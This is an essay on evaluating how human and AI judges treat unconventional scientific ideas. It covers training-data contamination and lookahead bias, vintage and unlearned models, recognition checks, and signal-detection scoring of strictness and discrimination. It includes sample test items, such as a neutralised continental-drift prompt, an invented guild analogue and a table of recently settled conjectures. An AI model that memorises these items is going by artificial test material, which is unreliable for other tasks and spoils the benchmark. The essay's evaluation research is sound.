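| "not yet known" | It implies that somebody found the force later |
| The tides and the push away from the poles are missing | The author's mistake has become a harmless gap |
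| There are no objections | The experts seem to have had no reasons |

Most of these hints would remain if letters replaced the subject matter, so the guessing test should reveal them. The test would probably not reveal the missing mistake, which a second person can find only by comparing the item with the compiler's list.

A better version follows the template:

> The accepted view is that two continents on opposite sides of an ocean have always been where they are now, and that they have similar fossils because a stretch of land once joined them and later sank. The rival claim is that the two continents were once joined and have moved apart. The evidence offered for it is that the facing coasts fit together roughly, and that some rocks and fossils on one side resemble those on the other. Gravity measurements also suggest that land floats on denser material, in which case a stretch of land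 could not easily sink. The proposed causes of the movement are the tides and a force that pushes land away from the poles. Critics object that calculations show both forces are far too weak to move a continent, and that earthquake records suggest the material underneath is too stiff to let one move. They add that the author seems to have started from the conclusion and collected only the evidence that suits it. Leaving the proposed causes aside, is the rival claim established, not established but worth pursuing, or not worth pursuing?

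This version restores the mistaken forces, Jeffreys's two objections and the complaint that Wegener was arguing for a cause. A judge can now reject the forces and still think the match between the rocks deserves an explanation. The foil would need the same six headings, with objections from its own critics. Nearly every educated reader will still recognise continental drift, however neutral the wording.

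## Keeping judges from recognising the ideas

Neutral wording cannot hide continental drift from anyone who learned about plate tectonics at school. They know that continents move, and the item has to state that claim, so they will accept it even if they have never heard of Wegener. An AI model has been trained on the same textbooks and much more.

*Contamination* is a judge's prior knowledge of how an idea fared, from training data or education. Most research on it comes from people who test AI forecasts on past events, whose outcomes may already be in the model's training data. They have tried several remedies, and the most convenient ones work badly.

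### How contamination hides resistance

Suppose a judge who knew none of the outcomes would accept 40 percent of the vindicated ideas and 20 percent of the foils. Now suppose the judge knows how half the ideas in each group turned out and answers accordingly. The judge accepts all the vindicated ideas they know and 40 percent of the others, or 70 percent overall, but only 10 percent of the foils. A judge who dismisses 60 percent of correct new ideas would therefore appear to dismiss only 30 percent.

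Even a vague memory can do most of this damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the model's honest estimate and the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest estimate + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (perfect memory), and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a judge with no memory of the outcome would put the probability that continents move at 0.1. The squared error would be 0.9², or 0.81. If w is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.55, so a judge who would have dismissed drift now thinks it slightly more likely than not. The squared error falls to about 0.20, a reduction of three quarters.

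In this model, the distortion is largest when the outcome surprised people and later texts covered it thoroughly, as happened with the best-known vindicated ideas. It nearly disappears when the outcome was obvious or obscure.

Contamination may already have affected comparisons of AI reviewers. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) asked several models to score ideas from papers that the ICLR 2024 conference had accepted or rejected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores matched the conference's decisions most closely, but it was the only model whose training data extended well past those decisions. The closer match may reflect better judgment or exposure to the results during training.

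Contamination occasionally makes a judge look more resistant. Someone who has read that Lykoudis was a quack, but nothing about the ulcer bacterium, may reject his idea because they trust what they read.

Recognising one idea can also change how a judge rates the others. A judge who spots continental drift and then the bacterial cause of ulcers may guess what the test is for, and start accepting any idea that sounds unfairly treated. If the judge is an AI model, the tester can prevent this by presenting each idea in a separate conversation. Human judges remember earlier ideas, so they should see the famous ones last or not at all.

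### A recognition check

A *recognition check* asks whether the judge identified the idea or its outcome. It has to come after the verdict, because asking earlier would send the judge searching their memory. Two questions cover most of it:

1. Does this remind you of a real idea, person or dispute? If so, which?
2. Do you know, rather than suspect, whether experts now accept the claim? What settled it?

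An item counts as recognised if the judge names the idea correctly or knows the outcome. Many people know that continents move but could not say who proposed it, so the first question alone would miss them. Some judges will also claim to recognise items they don't, and a few invented items, like the one about the pear mite, can show how often this happens.

When the evaluator is an AI model, the tester can add a stricter check in a fresh conversation. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model a company and a date but no news, and asks which way the outcome went. A model that has memorised later coverage will answer firmly, while one that hasn't should decline. For a historical item, the tester would give the claim without its evidence and ask whether experts now accept it.

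The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Vindicated ideas accepted | Foils accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Unrecognised | 5 of 12 | 4 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Across all items, this judge accepts 65 percent of the vindicated ideas and 20 percent of the foils, which looks respectable. Among the unrecognised items the figures are 42 and 25 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The tester should publish every row but draw conclusions about resistance only from the unrecognised items, even though this means a smaller sample. Recognised and unrecognised items may also differ in other ways, since ideas that nobody recognises may have had weaker arguments.

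A judge who passes the check may still know something about the idea. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models to describe ten recent papers from their titles alone, and none of the 50 answers showed any knowledge of the paper. But *IdeaScientist* acknowledges that this test cannot detect a memory of the paper's method or of a paraphrase. The judge's score on unrecognised items is therefore probably still slightly too high.

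### Telling the judge to forget

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what was known in 1924". Economists have tested this because they want to try out AI forecasts on past markets. They use the term *lookahead bias* for the problem of a forecast using information from after its supposed date.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of companies' investor calls from late 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 12.2 percent of its answers. When they told it to consider only information available at the time of the call, the term still appeared in 6.8 percent.

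Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it whether US economic growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5 percent. The instruction made no visible difference, as GPT-4o was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent of later ones that its training data covered. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40 percent of the time.

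A broader test found that telling models to ignore later knowledge only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before all the models' knowledge cutoffs and some after. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to ignore everything after January 1, 2023, closed 48 percent of this gap on average. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage. The instruction would probably also work less well on famous vindicated ideas, which are widely discussed too.

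Part of the remaining gap may arise because models know more about the period just before their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. But memory seems the likelier explanation for a difference that Li and colleagues found between two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen the answers, had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which could not. On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

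Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably expose this. In the same experiments, models trained to reason at length made slightly fewer references to later events in their explanations, yet had larger gaps than the other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits an explanation into single claims, dates each one and estimates its influence on the answer. This would catch a judge that mentions sea-floor spreading in an item set in 1924, but could miss one that finds continental drift unusually convincing without mentioning later evidence.

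### Hiding what the item is about

Masking removes identifying details instead of asking the judge to ignore them. Sarkar and Vafa deleted company names from their transcripts, but GPT-4 still identified the company 70 percent of the time. Deleting product names as well only reduced this to 61 percent. Longer extracts made identification easier, which is a problem for test items because they have to be long enough to contain an argument.

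Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. The remaining text was mostly bland talk of backlogs and advertising, but GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. An argument for continental drift is much more distinctive, so a model would probably recognise it even with those details removed.

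*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) proposes hiding the names of the things a model reasons about, such as genes, so that their reputations don't influence its analysis. The drift item could refer to "two large bodies" instead of two continents. But removing too much detail also removes evidence, since the fossils support drift only if the judge knows that the animals couldn't cross an ocean. If the judge then rejects the idea, the tester can't tell whether the judge resisted it or the missing details were reasons to accept it.

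### Models trained only on old text

Evans proposed training *vintage models* only on text from before a chosen year, partly to test whether AI methods can forecast or invent things that we know came later. These models could also act as judges, since a model whose training text never mentions plate tectonics has no knowledge of it to remove.

Evans also noted that a modern model may need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train, and that far less old text survives. The surviving text is a biased selection, because later generations kept what they cared about. To save money, Evans suggested training one model on text up to an early date, copying it, and training only the copy on newer text. A cheaper alternative is to train one model on text from all periods, with each document labelled by date, and ask it for answers from a given year, but later knowledge could leak into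 those answers.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. Despite filters for later text, it could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list laws he had signed and give some information about the Second World War. They also built a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on text from the web. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the difference. While teaching talkie to converse, they used a current AI model to grade its answers, which may have given it modern habits.

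Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested the cutoff of their model, TypewriterLM, in two ways. They first measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The probability was lower for events after 1913, while a modern model showed no such drop. They then asked it about individual events. Under a strict standard, the best version recalled 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of those after it.

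The low leak rate is reassuring, but a model that recalls so little of its own period may also contain leaks that testing doesn't reveal. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks they found to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue. Later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could therefore enter the training data, which is how the model learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

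These models' limited ability is a bigger obstacle than leakage when they are used to judge arguments. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM chose the right answer 27.9 percent of the time and talkie 35.6 percent, while guessing would get about 25 percent. If either model rejected continental drift, it might have failed to follow the argument for it.

A tester could compare the probabilities talkie assigns to "worth pursuing" and "not worth pursuing", but would get little useful explanation of the choice. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie did best among the openly available models when the test measured which of several given answers each model rated most probable. When models wrote their own answers, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge and inference, against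 96.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

If a model's training data stops in 1930, it still contains the debate about continental drift up to then, including the hostile reviews. The model might recognise Wegener's theory and repeat the opinion of the day instead of judging the argument afresh.

Even a clean and capable vintage model would be a different judge from a current model, so its verdicts could not show whether the current model dismisses new arguments about AI alignment. It could still help test reviewing instructions. If some instructions made a vintage model accept more vindicated ideas without accepting more foils, they would be worth trying on a current model.

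The two kinds of model are more alike when the cutoff is more recent. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly cutoffs, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. These models can only help with ideas accepted in recent decades, and they are small by current standards.

### Removing a claim from a trained model

A tester could try to delete one piece of knowledge from an existing judge instead of building a new one. Researchers call this *unlearning*. They continue training the model so that it becomes less likely to give certain answers, and often train it on other questions at the same time to preserve its other knowledge.

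In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether training a model to forget a scientific claim removes the claim or only the wording used in training. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims in different formats, trained models to forget one set, and tested them on both. In one experiment on computer science claims, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent on the targeted questions but only from 89 to 88 percent on the others, so the model still knew the claims.

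Forgetting did spread in some experiments. In one that used another method and medical claims, a Llama model's correct answers fell from 72 to 27 percent on the targeted questions and from 56 to 15 percent on the other questions. But its score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 65 to 47 percent.

Continental drift would be harder to remove than most claims, because modern explanations of earthquakes, volcanoes and mountain ranges all depend on it. A model that had lost those explanations too would judge geology poorly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether it has lost a piece of knowledge or learned not to output it.

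### Moving the argument to an invented setting

A tester can also keep the structure of an argument and change everything else. The case for drift was that two separate places share unlikely features, that the connection which supposedly explained them could not have vanished, and that the places themselves must therefore have moved. In an invented city it might become:

> Two guilds on opposite sides of a city follow the same forty rules in nearly the same order. The accepted explanation is that a covered street once joined their halls and later disappeared. But the city has never been known to remove a covered street. A clerk proposes that the guilds once shared a hall and moved apart. The clerk thinks a tax drove them out, though the tax was far too small to have done so. Is the idea worth a month in the archives?

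Few readers would recognise Wegener's theory in this item, but the disguise also removes what made the theory hard to believe. Guilds move all the time, whereas nobody had ever seen a continent move. The tester could add that no guild has moved in living memory, but the judge would still not have seventy years of geology as a reason to doubt the idea.

The invented version has no correct answer because its city and archive don't exist, and the clerk's idea isn't right just because continental drift turned out to be. The tester can only compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions, after independent readers have agreed that the evidence in both is about equally strong. If a judge calls drift established but says the clerk's idea isn't worth a month's work, the judge probably recognised drift.

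AI models may also apply real-world rules to an invented setting. In an invented physics where a steady push produces a steady speed, a model might state the rule correctly but then calculate as if the push produced acceleration. Before trusting the verdict, a tester should therefore ask the judge to restate the setting's rules and apply them to a simple case.

### Using obscure ideas

Underwood and colleagues took their questions from little-known books for this reason. To check that models had not memorised the books, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in, and none of the 240 answers was right.

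The result is encouraging, but a model can know a subject without having memorised a particular book, so the claim has to be obscure as well as its author. Lykoudis is obscure, but any doctor knows that an infection can cause ulcers and would see that his claim is correct without recognising his name. Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to surfaces would be unfamiliar to most people, but a chemist or an AI model may well know it.

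Keeping judges from recognising the ideas conflicts with the entry rule for vindicated ideas. The rule requires a document showing that the field accepted the claim, and an AI model may have read it. The best candidates are probably narrow findings that specialists settled in a few papers and that textbooks mention briefly or not at all. These take more work to document, and fewer people are competent to judge them.

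### Ideas settled after the cutoff

If the judge is a model, the tester can use ideas whose outcomes became known only after its training ended. Recognising such an idea doesn't reveal whether it was later accepted, so the tester can leave in the names of the theories and see how the judge responds to a real, current consensus.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows how this could work. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

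A program can easily do slightly better. A single condition rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so the program can try the other seven and then repeat the process on what remains. That takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91ⁿ. According to ETH, there is a constant *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so improvements of this kind would always leave an exponential. According to a stronger version, SETH, the best possible time gets as close as you like to 2ⁿ as the conditions get longer.

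In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a page of a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm needs about this many steps, apart from smaller factors:

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n)), where K is a constant

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for any *c*. The fraction shrinks very slowly, and the algorithm has no practical use. But the algorithm proves ETH false, and SETH is false too because it implies ETH.

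Some people had recorded doubts. In his lecture slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams put "~ 1%" beside the title, presumably his estimate of the chance that SETH was true. In an interview with Peterman before the refutation, he discussed a paper in which he had assigned likelihoods to open conjectures. He gave 80 percent to the claim that P differs from NP (roughly, that some problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check), a much lower figure than most of his colleagues would have given. He explained that surprisingly fast algorithms are found all the time, while proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everybody expected. He also said that SETH was convenient to believe, since it would mean that many textbook algorithms are already the best possible.

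These doubts do not amount to a prediction that ETH would fail, because ETH could be true even if SETH were false. Somebody who gave SETH a 1 percent chance of being true might still have believed ETH. The compiler should base the item on the claim Williams clearly doubted, or find an earlier text that argues against ETH itself.

The compiler also needs evidence of rejection that was published before the refutation. On November 1, after ETH had been refuted, Gasarch published an unusually frank note that called ETH widely believed and said he thought it was true. He said he had written the note two years earlier, but it still can't replace documents published beforehand. Expert opinion also varied. The abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study talk *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* presents ETH and SETH as hypotheses with important consequences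 whether they are true or false.

An item with an as-of date of September 2026 could include Williams's reason for expecting surprises and the objection that years of work had produced only exponential methods. The judge would then decide whether the search for a faster method deserves a year of a specialist's time. A judge can reasonably call ETH probably true, but one who answers that nobody should look for a faster method because everybody believes ETH is showing the resistance that the test is meant to find.

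The same few weeks supplied related items, including a foil:

| Unconventional claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT does not need exponential time | right |
| A program can find three numbers in a list that add to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps | right |
| A program can find all the shortest routes in a network in substantially fewer than n³ steps | right |
| The Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard some problems are even to solve approximately, is false | wrong |

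Gasarch had believed the conventional side of all four conjectures and was right about one. A judge who always doubted the conventional side would have been right about three, so this small group needs more conjectures where the conventional side was right.

The items become unusable as new models are trained. By 2027, training data will include the refutation, so a new model's acceptance of the idea will be uninformative. The items still work on older models preserved unchanged, but the tester needs a new set for each generation and can compare generations directly only if every outcome came after all their training cutoffs. Publishing the items in full makes them unusable sooner, so Underwood and colleagues released only a sample of theirs.

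A published cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the refutation. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff does not list every document in a model's training data. The tester should leave a margin of some months after the cutoff, turn off web search and still run the recognition check. A strong model might also work out the refutation for itself, as the companies' models did, but its verdict would then be legitimate.

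With enough recent items, a tester can estimate how much contamination inflates the score on older ones. Zhang and Stadie's method compares the judge with a second model trained before any of the outcomes were settled. Suppose the judge accepts 70 percent of vindicated ideas settled before its training cutoff and 45 percent of those settled after it, a drop of 25 points. If the second model's acceptance rate drops by 10 points between the same two groups, the remaining 15 points are probably contamination. This assumes that both models' rates would have dropped equally without contamination. A weak second model may miss differences between the groups, which would make contamination look larger than it is.

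Recent outcomes are also unrepresentative. A proof or decisive experiment can settle a question in a week, whereas geologists took half a century to accept continental drift. A test built from recent outcomes will therefore contain a lot of mathematics and few slow disputes about how to interpret evidence.

### Human judges

People cannot forget on request either, as Fischhoff found when he asked students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. They can also honestly deny having seen an idea they read about years ago and have forgotten.

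On the other hand, people know different things. A chemist may never have heard how a dispute in botany ended, so for almost any item, a tester with enough volunteers can find someone who does not recognise it. But outsiders may misunderstand the argument, and they may be more lenient than specialists, as they were in the experiment with medical proposals. If outsiders judge the historical items and specialists judge real submissions, the test may underestimate the specialists' resistance.

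The cleanest approach for both human and AI judges is to collect their verdicts on unsettled ideas and keep those verdicts sealed until the answers are known. No judge can have seen the outcome, so even specialists can judge work in their own field. But the tester may wait years, and many of the ideas may never get a clear answer.

A tester who needs results now should probably combine obscure historical ideas with recent ones and run the recognition check on both. The other remedies have narrower uses:

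| Remedy | Main weakness | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to ignore later knowledge | Much of the knowledge still affects the verdict | As a free addition to other remedies |
| Mask names and details | AI models often identify the source anyway, and heavy masking removes evidence | Items with few distinctive details |
| Use a vintage model | It is weak, may contain leaks and is not the judge in use | Trying out reviewing methods |
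| Unlearn the claim | The claim often survives in other wordings, or general ability suffers | Research on unlearning, for now |
| Move the argument to an invented setting | The strangeness may vanish, and no outcome exists | Detecting recognition of the original |
| Use obscure ideas | They take longer to document, and AI models may still know them | Most historical items |
| Use ideas settled after the cutoff | They expire, and quick proofs dominate | Testing current AI models |
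| Collect verdicts first and wait | Results may take years | Human specialists and long-term projects |

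## Scoring a judge

A judge's score depends partly on the question, even when the judge's opinion stays the same. Suppose a judge who has never heard of plate tectonics reads the items on continental drift and the expanding Earth, and gives drift a 5 percent chance of being right and expansion 1 percent. The judge would dismiss both if asked for a verdict on each claim, but would correctly pick drift if asked which is more likely. If asked whether either deserves a year of a geologist's time, the judge may well say yes to drift and no to expansion.

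### What to ask

An accept-or-dismiss verdict is closest to what referees give, but it shows only whether an idea passed the judge's threshold. A probability shows how far the idea was from that threshold. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes an AI judge that gave a 0.96 probability to the answer that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the researchers had set the judge to accept only answers it scored above about 0.98. From the verdict alone, the judge would have seemed unable to recognize the correct answer.

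Choosing between the two ideas in a matched pair involves no threshold, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The choice measures only discrimination, so a judge who would dismiss both ideas can still get a perfect score. The tester should also show each pair in both orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that even one of its stronger AI judges changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two options swapped places.

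A judge who calls an idea "worth pursuing" is recommending an action. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) point out in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that a decision-maker with several graded actions needs a separate threshold for each. A judge who rates ideas as "not worth pursuing", "worth pursuing" or "established" therefore has two thresholds, and the tester can score each one. The tester should count "I cannot follow the argument" separately, because it isn't a point on that scale. When a judge calls a foil worth pursuing, the false acceptance may be a consequence of sensible exploration rather than a lapse of judgement.

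If the judge has enough time, a tester can ask for both the graded verdict and a probability on every item, and then show the pairs. The pairs have to come last because they reveal that one idea in each is right.

### Grading the reasons

A judge might dismiss the expanding Earth because "continents can't move". The verdict is correct, but the same reason would also rule out continental drift. The foil's file records a weakness that a careful reader could have found, here the absurdly high density Earth would have had at half its present size. The tester can require the judge to name that weakness or another real one for full credit, and report the score with and without this requirement.

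*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) scores AI judges on pairs of answers, one faulty and one correct. The faulty answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced, and a judge gets credit for catching it only by saying that the standard was replaced. The correct answer cites the same standard, but for a date before the replacement existed. In a pilot, the correct answers exposed a model that objected to almost every old standard, whatever the date. That model would have looked excellent if only the faults it flagged had been counted.

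Reasons for dismissing correct ideas are just as useful, because they can show that the test item was flawed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. In about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections, the stated reason was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled the reviews, this reason disappeared and the models rejected fewer correct recommendations.

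### Separating discrimination from strictness

*Signal detection theory* was first applied to electronic signals, and psychologists adopted it for problems such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In this theory, each item gives the judge an impression of some strength, and the judge accepts the item if the impression exceeds a threshold. Correct ideas make a stronger impression on average, but some incorrect ideas make a stronger impression than some correct ones, so any threshold produces errors.

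We can model a judge's impressions as two bell curves along a line, one for foils and one for vindicated ideas. The foils' curve is centred at 0, and its standard deviation is the unit of distance. The other curve is centred at *d′*, which measures discrimination. The judge's threshold is at *t*.

Let *H* be the share of vindicated ideas the judge accepts and *F* the share of foils. The function *z*, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a distance on a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The share of foils above the threshold gives z(F) = −t, and the share of vindicated ideas above it gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

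d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A *d′* of 0 means the judge can't tell right ideas from wrong ones. Strictness, *c*, is the distance from the threshold to the point halfway between the curves, t − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A judge with a positive *c* is strict, and one with a negative *c* is lenient. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the "yes" answer, which reverses the signs, so the convention is worth checking when reading other papers.

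A simpler measure, *informedness*, needs no bell curves:

J = H − F

*J* is 0 for a judge who accepts everything and for one who accepts nothing, and in Liu and colleagues' audit, the novelty checks that came close to either extreme scored about 0. But *J* changes with the judge's strictness. A judge with a *d′* of 1.10 can have a *J* of 0.40, and if the same judge becomes strict enough to accept only 2 percent of foils, *J* falls to about 0.15.

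The formula for *d′* assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, *d′* will also change with the judge's strictness. The tester can check this assumption if the judge gives probabilities, but not if it gives only accept-or-dismiss verdicts. The tester calculates z(H) and z(F) at several probability cut-offs and plots one against the other. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1.

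The formulas also fail when a judge accepts all or none of a group, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy changes only these extreme shares, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where *n* is the number of items in the group. Another remedy, which may work better, adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of items in each group. Its advocates recommend doing this for every judge, even when no share is extreme. A single decision can still change *d′* considerably. If a judge accepts 24 of 40 vindicated ideas and no foils, these additions give a *d′* of about 2.5, but accepting one foil would lower it to about 2.0.

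### Two judges compared

Judge A accepts 24 of 40 vindicated ideas and 8 of 40 foils. Judge B accepts 32 and 16.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.10 | +0.29 | 0.40 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0.40 |

A is stricter than B but no less able. Both get 56 of the 80 items right, and if the assumptions hold, both would also pick the right idea in about 78 percent of randomly drawn pairs. But A dismisses twice as many correct ideas as B, so someone who saw only the vindicated ideas would call A the worse judge.

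The way an argument is presented can move a judge from A's position to B's. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. Adding a plausible explanation made the judges accept more wrong answers and more right ones. On average, *c* fell by about 0.4, with no clear change in *d′*. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, because the extra correct acceptances offset most of the extra errors.

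Chen and colleagues found a shift in the other direction. Some models rejected more correct recommendations when each came with a longer account of how carefully someone had checked it. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, although *d′* did not fall. So accuracy can stay nearly level while strictness changes a lot, and it can also drop when discrimination hasn't. Testers also have another reason to write every item to the same template, since the two experiments suggest that the amount of explanation alone may move the threshold.

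### Is the strictness aimed at new ideas?

Judge A may be just as strict with conventional ideas, so the tester needs A's verdicts on those too. Here are three results A might get:

| Conventional ideas accepted by A | d′ | c | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of right, 20% of wrong | 1.10 | +0.29 | A is strict with everything |
| 80% of right, 40% of wrong | 1.10 | −0.29 | A is stricter with unconventional ideas |
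| 90% of right, 40% of wrong | 1.53 | −0.51 | A is stricter with unconventional ideas and also worse at judging them |

The last row uses the invented acceptance rates from the earlier comparison of conventional and unconventional ideas. Discrimination, measured by *d′*, falls from 1.53 for conventional ideas to 1.10 for unconventional ones, so lowering the judge's threshold would correct its excessive strictness but not its weaker discrimination.

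A higher *c* for unconventional ideas still has two possible explanations. The judge may demand a stronger case for them, or may apply the same standard to all ideas but find unfamiliar ones slightly less convincing, whether or not their evidence is weaker.

Yue and Vance's experiment shows that a judge's slight doubt can lead it to reject many right answers. They set a strict cut-off for four AI judges, with each accepting only the 35 percent of a model's answers that it rated most probable. The judges then accepted 54 to 92 percent of the right answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but with the same cut-off they accepted only 13 to 45 percent of those about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia.

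A judge's probability estimates help show why it dismisses more correct unconventional ideas than correct conventional ones. If it gives both kinds the same probabilities of being correct, it is requiring a higher probability before it accepts an unconventional idea. If it gives the unconventional ideas lower probabilities, the difference arises when it assesses the ideas, and the tester should check whether the independent raters also thought the evidence for them was weaker.

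### Rare ideas and unequal costs

Half the unconventional ideas in this test are right. In practice the share is probably far smaller. Suppose A and B each read 1,000 unconventional arguments, of which 20 are right:

| | Right ideas accepted | Right ideas lost | Wrong ideas passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 | 8 | 196 |
| Judge B | 16 | 4 | 392 |

B saves four more right ideas than A and passes 196 more wrong ones, or 49 for each idea saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If passing a wrong idea costs one unit, say a day of somebody's time, the total costs are:

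| Cost of losing a right idea | Judge A | Judge B | Accept everything | Dismiss everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 396 | 980 | 20 |
| 30 | 436 | 512 | 980 | 600 |
| 49 | 588 | 588 | 980 | 980 |
| 100 | 996 | 792 | 980 | 2,000 |

If losing a correct idea is no worse than wasting a day, ignoring all unconventional arguments does the least harm. If it is as bad as wasting 100 days, using judge A is slightly worse than having no judge.

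The best threshold follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *R* be the cost of rejecting a right idea, *W* the cost of accepting a wrong one, and *q* the probability that the idea in front of the judge is right. Dismissing it costs qR on average, and accepting it costs (1 − q)W. The judge should therefore accept when:

q > W / (W + R)

If a right idea is worth 49 wasted days, the judge should accept anything with more than a 2 percent chance of being right.

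To connect this with the bell curves, let *p* be the share of ideas that are right and *L* the number of times likelier the judge's impression would be if the idea were right than if it were wrong. By Bayes' theorem the odds that the idea is right are L × p / (1 − p). The judge should accept when those odds exceed W/R, which means when:

L > [(1 − p) / p] × (W / R)

Swets and colleagues give the same rule in a fuller form that includes the benefits of correct decisions. With two equally wide normal curves, the natural logarithm of *L* at the threshold equals d′ × c, so the best strictness is:

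c = ln{[(1 − p) / p] × (W / R)} / d′

With 20 right ideas in 1,000, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 49. If *R* is 49 times *W*, the best *c* is 0, halfway between A and B. A's strictness would be ideal if losing a right idea were about 36 times as bad as wasting a day, and B's if it were about 68 times as bad. If the two were equally bad, the best *c* would be about 3.6, and a judge with this discrimination would accept only about one right idea in 750. That is close to the policy Stent defended for premature claims, and it makes sense if right ideas are rare and losing one does little harm. People who call such a judge closed-minded may be disagreeing about the size of *R*.

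The rule also shows why a judge shouldn't assume the test's proportions in real work. When half the items are right, a judge who gives an item a 50 percent probability has found no net evidence for or against it. The same finding about one of the 1,000 arguments would justify a probability of only 2 percent. The tester should tell every judge what proportion of right items to assume and how serious each kind of mistake is.

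Telling judges the payoffs may not be enough. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that people in experiments don't easily adjust their thresholds to match them. It may be safer to ask judges for a probability and let whoever bears the consequences apply the decision rule.

### What to do with a resistant judge

If a judge discriminates well but its threshold is too high, the simplest remedy is to collect probabilities and lower the cut-off. A tester who instead changed an AI judge's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, would have to measure both discrimination and threshold again. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found across 168,000 trials that temperature changed both in three models.

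Another remedy is to have a second judge read the arguments that the first dismisses. Suppose the second judge has the same abilities and strictness as A, makes errors independently, and can accept any of the 792 arguments that A dismissed. On average, the two judges together would dismiss about three right ideas and accept about 353 wrong ones. Both numbers are lower than judge B's, because two independent readings provide more information than one, but this method requires 792 more readings.

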